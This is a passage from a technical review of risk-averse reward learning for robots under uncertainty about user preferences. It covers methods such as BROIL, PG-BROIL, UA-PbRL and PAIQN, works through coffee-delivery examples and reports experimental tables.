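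Instead of searching over policies directly, the programme searches over *state-action frequencies*. For each state s and action a, u(s, a) is the expected number of times the robot takes a in s, with later steps counting less. The reward of a policy under hypothesis i is then a weighted sum, vᵢ = Σ u(s, a)rᵢ(s, a). The frequencies must be consistent with each other, so for every state s′,

Σₐ u(s′, a) = p₀(s′) + δ Σₛ,ₐ Pr(s′ | s, a)u(s, a).

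The left side counts the visits to s′. The right side adds the probability of starting there, p₀, to the arrivals from other states and from s′ itself, reduced by a discount factor δ. With N sampled hypotheses of probability pᵢ, the programme is

maximise λ Σᵢ pᵢvᵢ + (1 − λ)[σ − Σᵢ pᵢzᵢ / (1 − α)],

subject to the frequency constraints, u ≥ 0, zᵢ ≥ σ − vᵢ and zᵢ ≥ 0.

The extra variable zᵢ is the shortfall under hypothesis i. A version in the paper's appendix puts a plus sign before the sum of shortfalls, which must be a mistake because the objective could then grow without limit. Once the software has found the best u, the robot takes action a in state s with probability u(s, a) divided by the sum of u(s, b) over all actions b.

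The programme took about two minutes on an ordinary laptop for a grid of 3,600 states, not counting the time needed to obtain the posterior. Brown and colleagues compare this with an earlier method that maximised CVaR over chance outcomes for a known reward and took two hours on a grid of similar size. Preference uncertainty is easier to handle than chance outcomes because the reward under each hypothesis is linear in u.

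BROIL was tested on a standard problem in which a factory decides whether to replace parts of an ageing machine with four states of wear. The cost of replacement follows a normal distribution. The cost of doing nothing follows a gamma distribution, with a low average but a long tail of expensive damage that grows as the machine ages. There were no demonstrations, so the program drew 2,000 reward functions from these priors. With α = 0.99, conditional value at risk averaged over the worst 20.

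The risk-neutral policy never replaced anything, because doing nothing gave a higher average reward in every state. At λ = 0, the policy always replaced parts in the oldest state and sometimes did so in the second and third. Brown and colleagues report that policies between these extremes gave up a little average reward for a large improvement in CVaR, but they show the trade-off only as a curve. A policy tuned to 20 samples may look safer on those samples than on new ones.

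Most of the cautious policies were randomised. Randomising helps because vᵢ is an average over everything the policy does, so a robot can spread its exposure over several uncertain features. In the coffee example, a robot that may randomise stops taking the detour when λ exceeds about 0.69 instead of 0.76. Just above that point, it goes over the laptop on five of every nine trips and over the table on the other four. Splitting the trips helps because a user is unlikely to dislike both routes strongly. But a user who hates coffee above the laptop will still see it there on more than half of the trips, and the calculation only reflects that there are fewer such trips than before.

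In the red and white grid described earlier, BROIL also did better on average reward and CVaR than the maximin method LPAL and a risk-neutral method that matches the demonstrator's features. The comparison favours BROIL, since it optimises those two quantities. LPAL tried to match how often each colour appeared in the demonstration, which made its policy so random that it did not always reach the exit quickly. Brown and colleagues caution that BROIL does not guarantee safety. It protects against the hypotheses in the posterior, and people may find the resulting behaviour less safe than they expected.

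### From linear programmes to policy gradients

A robot arm's joint angles vary continuously, and its designers may not know exactly how its surroundings respond, so they cannot solve a linear programme over all states. Javed and colleagues therefore adapted BROIL to policy gradient methods, which adjust a neural network's parameters in small steps to make better actions more likely. Their method, PG-BROIL, repeats the following procedure.

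1. Run the current policy and record a set of trajectories.
2. Compute the average reward of these trajectories under each of the N reward hypotheses, which gives v₁ to v_N.
3. Find the threshold σ. The expression in the CVaR formula is made of straight segments that meet at the values vᵢ, so its maximum is at one of them, and the program only has to try N numbers.
4. Adjust the policy using all the hypotheses, with extra weight for those in the tail.

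For each recorded action, let Aᵢ be its *advantage* under hypothesis i, meaning how much better it is than what the policy does on average in that state. The size and direction of the adjustment depend on

w = Σᵢ pᵢAᵢ[λ + (1 − λ)/(1 − α) · 1(vᵢ ≤ σ)],

where the last factor is 1 for hypotheses in the tail and 0 for the rest. With λ = 0.5 and α = 0.95, a hypothesis in the tail counts 10.5 times its probability and any other counts half. The policy therefore improves mainly for the users it currently serves worst. The robot can use the same trajectories for all hypotheses, so caution requires more computation but no additional runs.

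Javed and colleagues first tested PG-BROIL with reward distributions they wrote themselves. In one test, a point-like robot moves towards a goal and can cross or avoid a grey region, which might be grass that hides mud or holes. Being in the region adds an uncertain bonus b to the reward.

| Bonus b | −500 | −40 | 0 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

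The printed reward formula subtracts b, but the text describes a positive b as favourable, so the minus sign appears to be an error. The average bonus is −25 − 2 + 0 + 12 + 20 = 5, so a risk-neutral robot has a slight reason to enter even without the shorter route. The average over the worst tenth is (−25 − 2)/0.1 = −270. On the bonus alone, a robot using that tail would enter only if λ were above 0.98. The experiment used α = 0.96, so the tail was the worst 4%. This lies entirely within the 5% chance of −500, so CVaR equalled the worst case.

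The robot went straight through the grey region at high values of λ, partly avoided it at 0.45 and almost entirely avoided it at low values. It crossed at values well below 0.98, presumably because the detour also loses reward for every extra step away from the goal. The policy with λ = 0 was trained to maximise only CVaR, but it did worse than the λ = 0.2 policy on both CVaR and average reward. Javed and colleagues attribute this to instability caused by the factor 1(vᵢ ≤ σ), which switches abruptly when a hypothesis enters or leaves the tail.

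They also tried the *entropic risk measure*, −(1/a) log E[exp(−aV)], which changes smoothly. Here a sets the degree of caution. For a normal posterior, the measure equals the mean minus a/2 times the variance, so in the coffee example X beats Z if a is below 1. The results were similar to CVaR's, and the measure was no more stable in a test of balancing a pole on a cart.

### Learning from a handful of comparisons

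In another set of experiments, Javed and colleagues used Bayesian REX to infer the posterior from comparisons. They tested PG-BROIL against robots that maximised the mean reward or the most likely reward. They also tested it against three methods that imitate demonstrations: behavioural cloning, which copies the demonstrator's actions; GAIL, which trains a policy until a classifier cannot tell it from the demonstrator; and RAIL, a version of GAIL that uses CVaR over chance outcomes.

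TrashBot is a simulated robot that should collect rubbish in a white area and stay out of the grey border. A researcher steered it by hand to produce the demonstrations, and it learned from only three comparisons between them. The other task, Reacher, requires an arm with two joints to reach a target. Five comparisons showed that the target was good, but no demonstration entered a red region of uncertain value. The arm then had to work in new layouts where this region sometimes lay between it and the target.

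| Method | TrashBot: pieces collected | TrashBot: steps in grey | Reacher: steps at target | Reacher: steps in uncertain region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 3.4 ± 1.8 | 2.7 ± 6.2 | 39.9 ± 62.3 | 11.3 ± 27.4 |
| GAIL | 2.2 ± 1.5 | 3.7 ± 9.9 | 5.1 ± 13.0 | 2.3 ± 1.7 |
| RAIL | 1.1 ± 1.2 | 2.2 ± 6.9 | 4.6 ± 27.0 | 2.1 ± 1.2 |
| Most likely reward | 2.6 ± 1.5 | 1.2 ± 2.7 | 16.8 ± 30.4 | 28.4 ± 37.7 |
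| Mean reward | 1.6 ± 1.3 | 1.2 ± 1.7 | 94.5 ± 70.1 | 13.5 ± 35.0 |
| PG-BROIL | 8.4 ± 0.5 | 0.1 ± 0.1 | 102.0 ± 60.5 | 1.7 ± 7.2 |

The ranges are standard deviations over 10 random seeds for TrashBot and 3 for Reacher, with 100 test episodes each. Episodes had 100 steps in TrashBot and 200 in Reacher.

In TrashBot, hedging made the robot better at its task. The mean reward gave about equal weight to being in the white area and to picking up rubbish, so the robot could earn a lot by staying in the white area. PG-BROIL also considered the hypotheses in which white had a negative weight, under which staying there scored badly but collecting rubbish still earned reward. The posterior had only 20 hypotheses, so with α = 0.95 the tail contained only one. With λ = 0.8, that hypothesis had 24% of the weight in the objective and the others 4% each.

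The result for the grey border is less certain. In a separate comparison with GAIL in the appendix, PG-BROIL collected 9.2 ± 2.2 pieces but spent 2.0 ± 5.9 steps in the grey area. That is more than the 1.2 steps that the robot maximising mean reward spent there in the main results.

Reacher is closer to the coffee problem. The uncertain region's weight ranged from −1 to +1 across the hypotheses, but the mean happened to be positive, so the robot that used the mean often entered the region. PG-BROIL mostly stayed out and spent about as much time at the target. But the standard deviations are large, and there were only three seeds. Counting steps in the uncertain region also favours caution by design, as counting lava contacts did in Lavaland. In an earlier test with a hand-written distribution, Javed and colleagues gave the same region an 80% chance of a bonus.

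For the Atari game *Boxing*, the program learned from three comparisons of games by weak players. The reward's three features were hitting the opponent, being hit and keeping away. PG-BROIL scored 23.9 ± 13.5 (hits landed minus hits taken), while the other five methods averaged between −15.0 and 1.7. Both the mean reward and the most likely reward put most of their weight on landing hits, which led the player to stay close and take many punches. These results also come from three seeds with 100 episodes each.

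The published results use the best λ for TrashBot (0.8) and for *Boxing* (0.3), and the Reacher results use 0.15. Someone deploying a robot can't choose λ by finding the best value this way, because that requires scoring the robot on the true task. The other methods had no equivalent setting to tune. When the level α was 0.8 or below, λ had little or no effect on behaviour. All three tasks had just two or three features, which Javed and colleagues designed by hand. So the experiments show that some degree of hedging can help a great deal when comparisons are ambiguous, but not that a designer could find that degree in advance.

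Research on training with CVaR continues, for example in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026). Brown (2025), in *Leveraging Human Input to Enable Robust, Interactive, and Aligned AI Systems*, still favours hedging against uncertainty rather than trying to identify the user's one true reward. He adds that a system should ask for more input when it is too uncertain to choose how to act.

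### When some behaviours have been compared more often than others

BROIL and PG-BROIL need a list of complete reward hypotheses. In *A Distributional Approach to Uncertainty-Aware Preference Alignment Using Offline Demonstrations*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) instead learn a distribution of rewards for each step of a trajectory. Their method, UA-PbRL, uses a fixed set of comparisons in which people have judged some trajectories often and others only once or twice, so some reward estimates are based on very little evidence.

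UA-PbRL uses the answers to estimate each trajectory's probability of beating an average trajectory. A Beta distribution represents the uncertainty about this probability, and its two parameters work like counts of wins and losses. If both counts start at one, 6 wins and 4 losses give a mean of 0.58 with a standard deviation of 0.14. With 60 wins and 40 losses, the mean is 0.60 and the standard deviation is 0.05. If trajectories are continuous and the same one rarely occurs twice, a neural network predicts the two parameters, so that answers about one trajectory also inform the estimates for similar ones.

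A second network predicts a mean and a variance for the reward at each step. During training, the program samples rewards from this network, moves them towards the values that best fit both the comparisons and the Beta distributions, and trains the network on the adjusted rewards. A third network then learns the distribution of total future reward from the recorded data, with a penalty for overestimating actions that are rare in the data. The policy maximises CVaR over this distribution. To do this correctly over many steps, it tracks the reward collected so far. The tail is the worst 10%, which Xu and colleagues write as α = 0.1 and Brown and colleagues would write as α = 0.9.

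Xu and colleagues added random noise to the robot's movements in a risky region. Simulated comparisons slightly favoured trajectories through this region, by 60% to 40% in the maze tasks. The noise made trajectories more varied, so each one appeared in fewer comparisons. They ran each experiment with four seeds and measured the average return, the average return in the worst 10 of 100 test episodes, and the number of steps in the risky region. The results for a simulated four-legged robot include two reduced versions of the method.

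| Method | Average return | Worst tenth of episodes | Steps in risky region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward, average value | −1,815 ± 96 | −3,092 ± 64 | 58.4 ± 4.9 |
| Ensemble of rewards, CVaR | −1,677 ± 70 | −2,592 ± 102 | 51.2 ± 5.6 |
| UA-PbRL without vote counts | −2,061 ± 100 | −2,577 ± 114 | 44.4 ± 7.9 |
| UA-PbRL with average instead of CVaR | −1,768 ± 44 | −2,635 ± 104 | 53.2 ± 6.6 |
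| UA-PbRL | −1,896 ± 70 | −2,215 ± 99 | 21.8 ± 3.9 |

Both the vote counts and CVaR contributed. Compared with the version that maximised the average, the full method had about 7% lower average return, but its losses in the worst tenth were 16% smaller. More caution did not always reduce the worst losses further, because when the policy considered only the worst 5%, its return in the worst tenth fell to −2,420, even though it spent slightly less time in the risky region (19.1 steps).

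The pattern was similar for a simulated swimming robot. Of the seven methods, UA-PbRL had the highest average return over the worst tenth of episodes and the lowest over all episodes. In one of three mazes, it spent 5.2 ± 7.3 steps in the risky region, compared with 121.2 ± 5.9 for the single-reward method, and had about the same average return. In another maze, its average return over the worst tenth of episodes was −16.6 ± 58.9, compared with −60 for the single-reward method. The wide spread means that the size of the benefit depended heavily on the seed.

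Xu and colleagues also used real people's comparisons from a public benchmark for two simulated walking and running robots. They added random penalties for leaning too far or moving too fast, each with a 10% chance. UA-PbRL had the best worst-tenth return on all four datasets. On one, its average return was 679, against 518 for the risk-averse ensemble, and the robot never leaned too far. On another, its average return was 551, against 553 for the method with a single reward.

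On language models, UA-PbRL did only slightly better than another method that learns a distribution of rewards. The model trained with UA-PbRL beat the original model on 65.7% of 280 prompts, compared with 62.9% for the other method, a difference of about eight prompts. With a smaller model, UA-PbRL led by only one prompt.

UA-PbRL performed well in these tests, but the tests provide limited evidence about preference uncertainty. The danger came from noise or random penalties, and the worst tenth is of test episodes, not reward hypotheses. In the navigation tasks, the dangerous region also had the sparsest comparisons in the training data. If people had often judged trips through the danger and rarely judged the safe detour, UA-PbRL would have treated the detour as the uncertain option.

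UA-PbRL also measures uncertainty less directly than a posterior does. Xu and colleagues prove that its updates converge to the best-fitting rewards from any starting point, so if the program ran them to the end, all of its samples would be identical. The program stops after a fixed number of updates, so the spread among its samples depends on that number as well as on the votes. Xu and colleagues argue that the spread is still informative because it shrinks faster for trajectories with more votes.

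The method also draws a new reward at each step, so errors can cancel out along a trajectory. But a mistake about a single preference affects every step in the same way, so the method would underestimate how much such a mistake could matter when a robot carries coffee along the full length of a table.

*Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) addresses the related problem of corrupted feedback. According to *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (2026), CVaR-based methods make the robot's planner sensitive to risk but do not model how the person giving the feedback feels about risk.

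## Doubt about preferences, chance outcomes and the user's own attitude to risk

A designer can calculate CVaR for any uncertain reward, whatever the cause of the uncertainty. Papers on cautious robots therefore apply the same formula to different sources of uncertainty, and a robot designed to guard against one source may not guard against another.

Suppose path X, over the laptop, is now worth 3 more than the detour if all goes well, but there is a 5% probability that a crossing loses 20. The reason could be preference uncertainty, if the arm never spills but there is a 5% probability that this user hates coffee above the laptop, in which case every crossing loses 20. It could also be outcome uncertainty, if the user doesn't mind the route but one crossing in 20 spills coffee on the keyboard. Or the 5% could measure disagreement between users, if the robot serves an office of 20 people,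 one of whom hates coffee above their laptop.

In all three cases, crossing is worth 2 more than the detour on average and 17 less in the worst 5%. A robot that mixes the average with CVaR takes the detour whenever λ, the weight on the average, is below about 0.89. It cannot distinguish the three cases using this formula.

Unlike doubt about preferences and chance outcomes, the user's own attitude to risk is not a source of losses. Two users may agree that a spill is a loss of 20 and still disagree about whether a 5% chance of one is worth taking. A user can feel cautious or relaxed about spills, but hardly about the robot's uncertainty about their preferences, since they already know whether they mind coffee above the laptop. So λ in BROIL describes how careful the robot should be about that uncertainty, and the user's willingness to gamble may be a poor guide to setting it.

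### What a hundred deliveries average out

A loss of 20 with probability 0.05 has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of √(400 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 4.4. If the loss comes from independent spills, the average loss over 100 deliveries has a standard deviation of 0.44. If the loss depends on whether this user minds the route, the standard deviation of the average stays at 4.4 because preference uncertainty does not average out over deliveries.

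The difference is larger in the tail. In the worst 5% of possible series of 100 deliveries, spills lose the user about 2 per trip, so crossing is still worth about 1 more per trip than the detour. With preference uncertainty, the worst 5% is a user who loses 20 on every trip, so crossing is worth 17 less per trip than the detour. A robot that applies CVaR to the whole series would therefore cross the laptop when the uncertainty is about spills and take the detour when it is about preferences. A robot that applies CVaR to each trip separately would take the detour in both cases.

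If everyone in the office receives five of the 100 deliveries, the average loss per delivery is exactly 1. The total does not vary, but one person loses 20 on all five of their deliveries.

| Source of the loss | Standard deviation of the average cost over 100 deliveries | What would reduce the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Preference uncertainty | 4.4 | Feedback from this user |
| Outcome uncertainty | 0.44 | A steadier arm or a lid on the cup |
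| Disagreement between users | 0, with equal service | Knowing who ordered the coffee |

Rigter (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, makes a similar point about robots that are unsure how their surroundings work. If a robot will repeat a task many times, planning for the average outcome within each candidate model is natural, because the luck of each run averages out. Doubt about which model is correct does not average out in this way. If the robot doesn't know whether its gripper spills one cup in twenty or one in five, repeating the task doesn't remove the risk of planning with the wrong rate, because the true rate is the same on every trip.

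### What a single model of both loses

When preferences and outcomes are both uncertain, the variance of the average reward over n deliveries has two parts:

Var(average) = Var[E(V | θ)] + E[Var(V | θ)] / n.

V is the reward of one delivery. The first term is the variance between possible users, which stays the same however many trips are averaged. The second is the variance in outcomes for a given user, which shrinks with the number of trips, n. If the two losses of 20 each have an independent 5% probability, each term contributes 19 on a single trip, for a total of 38. Over 100 trips, the variance of the average reward per trip is 19 + 0.19 = 19.19. This figure can't be calculated from the total of 38 alone, because it could be anything from 0.38 to 38 depending on how the total divides between the two terms.

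The model also loses the information needed to decide what to do next. One question to the user could remove the first 19, but no answer will change how often the arm spills. The cost maps of Triest and colleagues, described earlier, have this problem, and so does UA-PbRL, which draws a new reward at every step.

It is sometimes reasonable to merge the two kinds of uncertainty. Rigter proposes a method that optimises CVaR over both at once. It treats the robot's beliefs about its environment as part of the situation it plans in, and these beliefs improve with experience. Because CVaR applies to the total reward of a whole run, losses that recur throughout the run count in full. However, the robot can only plan to learn what it will be able to observe. After a hundred crossings, a deployed coffee robot would have a good estimate of its spill rate, but without feedback it would have learned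 nothing about whether the user minds the route.

### Imitation that avoids bad luck

Risk-averse imitation learning deals with outcome uncertainty. *RAIL* (Santara, Naik and colleagues, 2017) reports that on several simulated tasks, policies trained with GAIL, the classifier-based imitation method, had disastrous runs more often than the expert did. To try to reduce such runs, whatever the expert's own attitude to risk, RAIL adds a penalty for the CVaR of a run's cost, using costs derived from the classifier.

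Santara and colleagues compared the methods on five simulated robots. The table gives the average true cost of the worst 10% of runs, where lower is better.

| Task | Expert | GAIL | RAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 6.3 | 13.3 | 9.4 |
| Hopper | −2,675 | −1,348 | −3,728 |
| Half-cheetah | −3,357 | −2,221 | −2,946 |
| Walker | −2,311 | −3,359 | −3,940 |
| Humanoid | −4,591 | −1,299 | −4,640 |

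RAIL did better than GAIL on every task and better than the expert on three. But each number comes from 50 runs, so the worst 10% is only five runs, and a single fall could change the result considerably.

We can learn little from these results about a robot with the wrong reward. To calculate CVaR over chance outcomes, a program runs a policy many times, scores every run with the same reward function and averages the worst scores. Suppose the learned reward gives the laptop a weight of zero and the arm never spills. Every crossing then scores 3 more than the detour, so the CVaR of crossing is also 3 more, and the robot crosses even at its most cautious setting. More runs don't help because they all use the same estimate of what the user wants. Any method that learns the distribution of outcomes under a single reward has the same limitation.

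RAIL's cost function changes during training as the classifier learns to detect new differences between the robot and the demonstrator. But if the demonstrator never came near a laptop, the classifier has no data showing whether that was deliberate. This may partly explain why RAIL scored poorly on TrashBot, where the task was ambiguous.

*Risk-Sensitive Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2018) aims for a robot that does at least as well as the expert on a combination of average cost and CVaR, which ordinary imitation cannot ensure. Brown and colleagues point out that such methods assume a risk-averse expert, and they see no obvious way to adapt them to uncertainty about the reward. BROIL's policies can be safer than the demonstrations because it does not try to match the demonstrator's attitude to risk.

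BROIL and PG-BROIL have the opposite weakness, because they average over outcomes before they consider the worst reward hypotheses. Suppose the robot spills on one crossing in 20 and every hypothesis assigns a spill a penalty of 20. If the expected reward for crossing is 2 higher than for the detour under every hypothesis, the robot crosses even at λ = 0. A designer who worries about both spills and misunderstood preferences has to protect against each of them, for example by using BROIL with a separate limit on how often the robot may spill.

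### Learning from comparisons when outcomes are random

In *RA-PbRL*, Zhao, Aguilar Escamill and colleagues (2024) study how quickly a robot can learn a policy that avoids bad outcomes when its only feedback is comparisons between trajectories. A comparison gives evidence about the reward of a whole trajectory, and there are usually many ways to divide that reward among the steps, so the measure of risk must depend only on the total.

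They show that two kinds of measure meet this condition. A *static* measure is computed once, from the distribution of the total reward. A *nested* measure is applied again at each step to everything that might follow. Suppose the arm passes two corners and at each has an independent 5% chance of splashing the coffee, with a penalty of 20 per splash. The static CVaR over the worst 5% of trips is a penalty of 21, because nearly all of those trips involve only one splash. The nested CVaR is a penalty of 40, as if the coffee always splashed at both corners, although that happens on only one trip in 400.

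Their algorithm keeps every reward function and every model of the environment that is still consistent with the data. It discards a policy only if another policy beats it under all of them. It then runs the two remaining policies whose values could differ most and asks for a comparison. Regret here is the shortfall in the risk measure itself compared with the best policy. For the static measure, the bound on total regret over K rounds grows roughly in proportion to √K, so the bound on average regret per round roughly halves when the number of rounds quadruples. The bound is also inversely proportional to the fraction of outcomes in the tail, so it is 20 times as large for the worst 5% as for the plain average.

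The nested measure is harder to learn. Its bound grows if the robot rarely visits some situation or sees some feature, because a rare situation can dominate the nested tail. Zhao and colleagues construct problems in which no better analysis could remove this dependence.

The algorithm was tested on a small four-state problem and on a simulated running robot, with 10,000 comparisons for the robot. The answers were generated from the true reward. The results are regret curves, which are lower than those of earlier methods.

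The guarantee applies to a robot that is still learning. The algorithm is cautious about outcomes but, like the planner of Nabail and colleagues, favours options whose reward is uncertain. In deployment, a robot following the same rule would carry coffee over the laptop because it is unsure of the reward for doing so.

### How the user feels about risk

Most preference learning assumes that people evaluate a gamble by its *expected utility*, which multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. If action A leads to outcome oᵢ with probability pᵢ, its value is

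V(A) = Σᵢ pᵢ θ·φ(oᵢ).

*Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* compares this with cumulative prospect theory, a model of how people actually choose that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1992. In prospect theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. A gain of x has the value xᵃ, and a loss of x has the value −bxᵃ. With b above 1, losses count for more than equal gains. People also distort probabilities, according to

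w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)ᶜ).

For c below 1, the weighting function w gives rare events too much weight. One of the paper's profiles uses Tversky and Kahneman's estimates of a = 0.88, b = 2.25 and two values for c, 0.61 and 0.69, which apply to gains and losses respectively in the original theory. If there are several gains or losses, the weights depend on cumulative probabilities, but with one gain and one loss they are the two values of w.

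In the version of the coffee example where the arm may spill, a user whose reference point is the detour sees crossing the laptop as a 95% chance of gaining 3 and a 5% chance of losing 17. The expected utility of crossing is 2, so a user who averages correctly prefers it. With Tversky and Kahneman's numbers, the user treats the 5% chance as about 12% and the 95% chance as about 85%. The gain then contributes 2.2 and the loss −3.2, so crossing has a value of about −1 and the user prefers the detour.

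A robot that assumes the user maximizes expected utility would misread this choice. Under that assumption, the detour is better only if the loss from a spill is more than 60, so the robot would tend to overestimate the loss, which is really 20. This could cause mistakes elsewhere. For example, if the robot later has to choose between a certain spill and an evasive movement with a loss of 40, it would choose the movement, and the user would lose 20 more than necessary.

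The user's choice also depends on the reference point. Suppose the same user regards a direct delivery without a spill as normal. The detour is then a certain loss of 3, with a value of −5.9, and crossing is a 5% chance of losing 20, with a value of −3.7. The user now prefers to cross, although no outcome or probability has changed. To predict the user's choices, a robot would need to know what the user regards as normal.

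The paper tests the two models in simulated navigation around pedestrians. The robot can take seven actions, such as slowing down or turning left, and 50 simulations of each action give its range of outcomes. The reward depends on five features: distance to pedestrians, how far they have to change course, progress, smoothness and collisions. Artificial users compare actions by either expected utility or prospect theory, and one prospect-theory profile is more sensitive to risk than the estimates above. One learner assumes expected utility, while the other estimates the reward weights together with the parameters of prospect theory.

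When the artificial user followed prospect theory, the learner that modeled prospect theory had substantially lower regret in new scenes than the simpler learner, and its regret kept falling as it received more comparisons. When the user followed expected utility, the simpler learner did better because it had fewer parameters to estimate.

These results are preliminary, with five random seeds and no human participants. As expected, each learner did best with the kind of user it assumed, but real people may fit neither model. The regret measure also uses the artificial user's own way of valuing gambles, so a robot does well by acting on the user's exaggerated fear of rare events. Some users might want this, while others might prefer the robot to correct for that fear.

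### Acting when the right attitude is unknown

A robot could also treat the right attitude to risk as unknown. *Preference-Augmented Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Navigation* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called PAIQN. In this work, a preference is a way of weighing good and bad chance outcomes. The reward function is fixed, and no user gives feedback.

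PAIQN builds on distributional reinforcement learning, which predicts the whole range of total future rewards for each action instead of only the average. At deployment, the network predicts 64 values for each action, z₁ to z₆₄, evenly spaced from the worst luck to the best. An attitude to risk is a set of weights on these values. Equal weights give the average, and CVaR puts all the weight on the lowest values. During training, the vehicle often chooses actions using random weights, which gradually return to equal ones. At deployment, it scores each action by its least favourable weighting,

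min_w Σₖ wₖzₖ, subject to Σₖ wₖ log(64wₖ) ≤ ρ,

where the weights add up to 1 and ρ limits how far they may depart from equal weights. The solution makes each weight proportional to exp(−szₖ), with s just large enough to reach the limit. The vehicle then takes the action with the highest score.

The least favourable weighting always moves weight towards low rewards, so the rule amounts to a single risk measure with ρ as its setting. Zhang and colleagues used separate validation scenarios to set ρ to 0.005 for a simulated boat and 0.0001 for a simulated indoor drone. If the predicted rewards follow a normal distribution, the rule subtracts √(2ρ) standard deviations from the average, which is 0.1 for the boat and 0.014 for the drone. CVaR at α = 0.95 would subtract 2.06, so the rule is mild at these values.

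The boat had to reach a goal past obstacles and currents that it could not sense. Each difficulty level had 150 layouts. In the table, DQN is a standard method that learns only average rewards. The other methods share the same PAIQN training but use different rules at deployment.

| Method | Easy: success / collision | Medium: success / collision | Hard: success / collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 87.3% / 12.7% | 78.7% / 22.0% | 66.7% / 33.3% |
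| PAIQN, average | 96.0% / 4.0% | 86.7% / 13.3% | 82.7% / 18.0% |
| PAIQN, CVaR over the lowest quarter | 8.7% / 88.0% | 10.7% / 89.3% | 8.7% / 90.7% |
| PAIQN, least favourable weighting | 97.3% / 2.7% | 90.0% / 10.0% | 86.7% / 13.3% |

Most of the improvement came from training. In the hard setting, a distributional network with ordinary training succeeded 73.3% of the time when it acted on the average. PAIQN's training raised this to 82.7%, and the least favourable weighting raised it to 86.7%. The last gain is six runs out of 150, which could be due to chance.

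The most cautious rule, which concentrates on bad outcomes, was by far the most dangerous. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to its ignoring three quarters of the predicted distribution. They also count leaving the test area as a collision, so some of the recorded collisions may be cases where the boat left the area while avoiding obstacles.

For the drone, the least favourable weighting gave an 84.3% success rate and a 7.0% collision rate. The distributional network with ordinary training, at its best fixed CVaR level, succeeded less often (70.2%) but collided slightly less often (6.2%). So the drone results support the claim of better task success but not of fewer collisions. PAIQN's average rule did almost as well as the least favourable weighting, with 84.0% success and 7.5% collisions, as one would expect with such a small ρ.

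### When users disagree

*DARC* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies a risk measure to disagreement between people. Language models often generate several answers and return the one with the highest predicted rating. DARC instead ranks the answers by the entropic risk measure of their ratings, so strong dislike from some people lowers an answer's score more than it lowers its average rating. One version then takes the answers that score close to the best and returns the one people disagree about least.

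In tests with human raters, this version averaged 8.08, compared with 7.56 for the usual method, and the standard deviation between raters fell from 0.67 to 0.55. On the fifth of prompts with the most disagreement, the average rose from 7.62 to 8.34 and the standard deviation fell from 1.00 to 0.65. A method that doesn't simply maximise the average can still end up with a higher one because, with few raters, the answer with the highest average may have scored well by chance, and the average is less reliable when opinions are divided.

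Zou and colleagues offer a method for cases where ratings from several people are not available. They slightly reword an answer and measure how much a reward model's score changes. The size of the change correlated with human disagreement at 0.65, which makes it useful for finding contentious prompts. But it measures how unstable the reward model is, so it may not separate doubt about ratings from real differences between people.

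In the office of 20, crossing scores 0.2 higher than the detour on the entropic measure when the degree of caution is 0.1, but 3.5 lower when it is 0.2. The more cautious robot would take the detour for everyone, which is 3 worse per delivery for the 19 people who don't mind it crossing. An office robot can usually identify whose coffee it is carrying, so it could learn separate weights for each person and take the detour only for the colleague who wants it. A language model may have to give a single answer to people it cannot tell apart.

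## What caution costs, and when to ask the user instead

A cautious coffee robot takes the detour Z, which is worth 0.5 to every user, instead of path X over the laptop, which is worth 1 on average. It therefore gives up an average of 0.5 per delivery, but the effect differs between users. Suppose the laptop and table weights are each +1 or −1 with equal probability, which keeps their means at 0 and their standard deviations at 1. Users who like having coffee carried over the laptop would get 2 from X, so they lose 1.5 per delivery with the detour. Users who dislike it would get 0 from X, so they gain 0.5.

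Maximin puts no limit on how much average reward the robot gives up to improve its worst case. The lowest reward of X is 0, so the robot would take the detour even if Z were worth only 0.01, giving up 0.99 of average reward to raise its worst case by 0.01. The off-road vehicle, the simulated four-legged robot and the planner of Bakshi and Bose, all described earlier, had more moderate losses of roughly 6% to 14% in speed or return.

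### Good surprises and missing safe options

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a pot of gold to raise the main objection to caution, which is that it can also keep a robot away from good things. Neither gold nor lava appeared on the training map, so the robot has no evidence about either. Suppose an unfamiliar object is worth either +10 or −10. Maximin counts it as −10 even if the chance of −10 is only 1%. With that same 1% chance, CVaR over the worst 5% of outcomes is 6, because gold makes up four fifths of that tail, and the robot would collect the object. At even odds, however, the whole tail is lava and CVaR is also −10. If the robot then stays away and nobody tells it more, it never learns whether it avoided gold or lava.

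Liampas calls it "blindness to success" when a planner gives certainty so much weight that it ignores its goal and stays wherever is safe. He says a large enough penalty on variance could make a robot choose a harmful action because its result is certain. One of his planners subtracts 100 times the variance from the average reward. X then scores 1 − 100 = −99, so a robot with no detour available would prefer a certain loss of 50 to X.

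Caution is harder still when no option is safe. When inverse reward design uses the initial state as its reference, a very uncertain robot tries to stay where it is. That may be fine on a lawn, but a car cannot stay at the end of a slip road. Suppose the car makes a new plan every second. Waiting another second has a reward of −0.1, while merging has a reward of 5 for most passengers and −1 for a passenger who hates tight gaps. Under maximin, the car compares the worst cases, −0.1 and −1, and waits, then makes the same choice a second later. After ten seconds, its total reward is −1, as bad as the worst merge, and it still hasn't merged. If it compared complete plans, waiting forever would have the worst outcome, so the car would merge at once. A demonstration of a driver merging can also help, because it gives the robot a baseline in which merging is normal.

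### Choosing how careful to be

A robot with risk weight λ gives up one unit of average reward if it gains more than λ/(1 − λ) units of CVaR. At λ = 0.8 it needs more than four units, and at λ = 0.2 more than a quarter of a unit. This exchange rate is easier to think about than λ, and a designer can choose it based on the stakes. Four to one may suit a robot that might annoy someone by crossing their laptop, but a robot that hands hot drinks to children should require a much smaller gain in CVaR for each unit of average reward it gives up.

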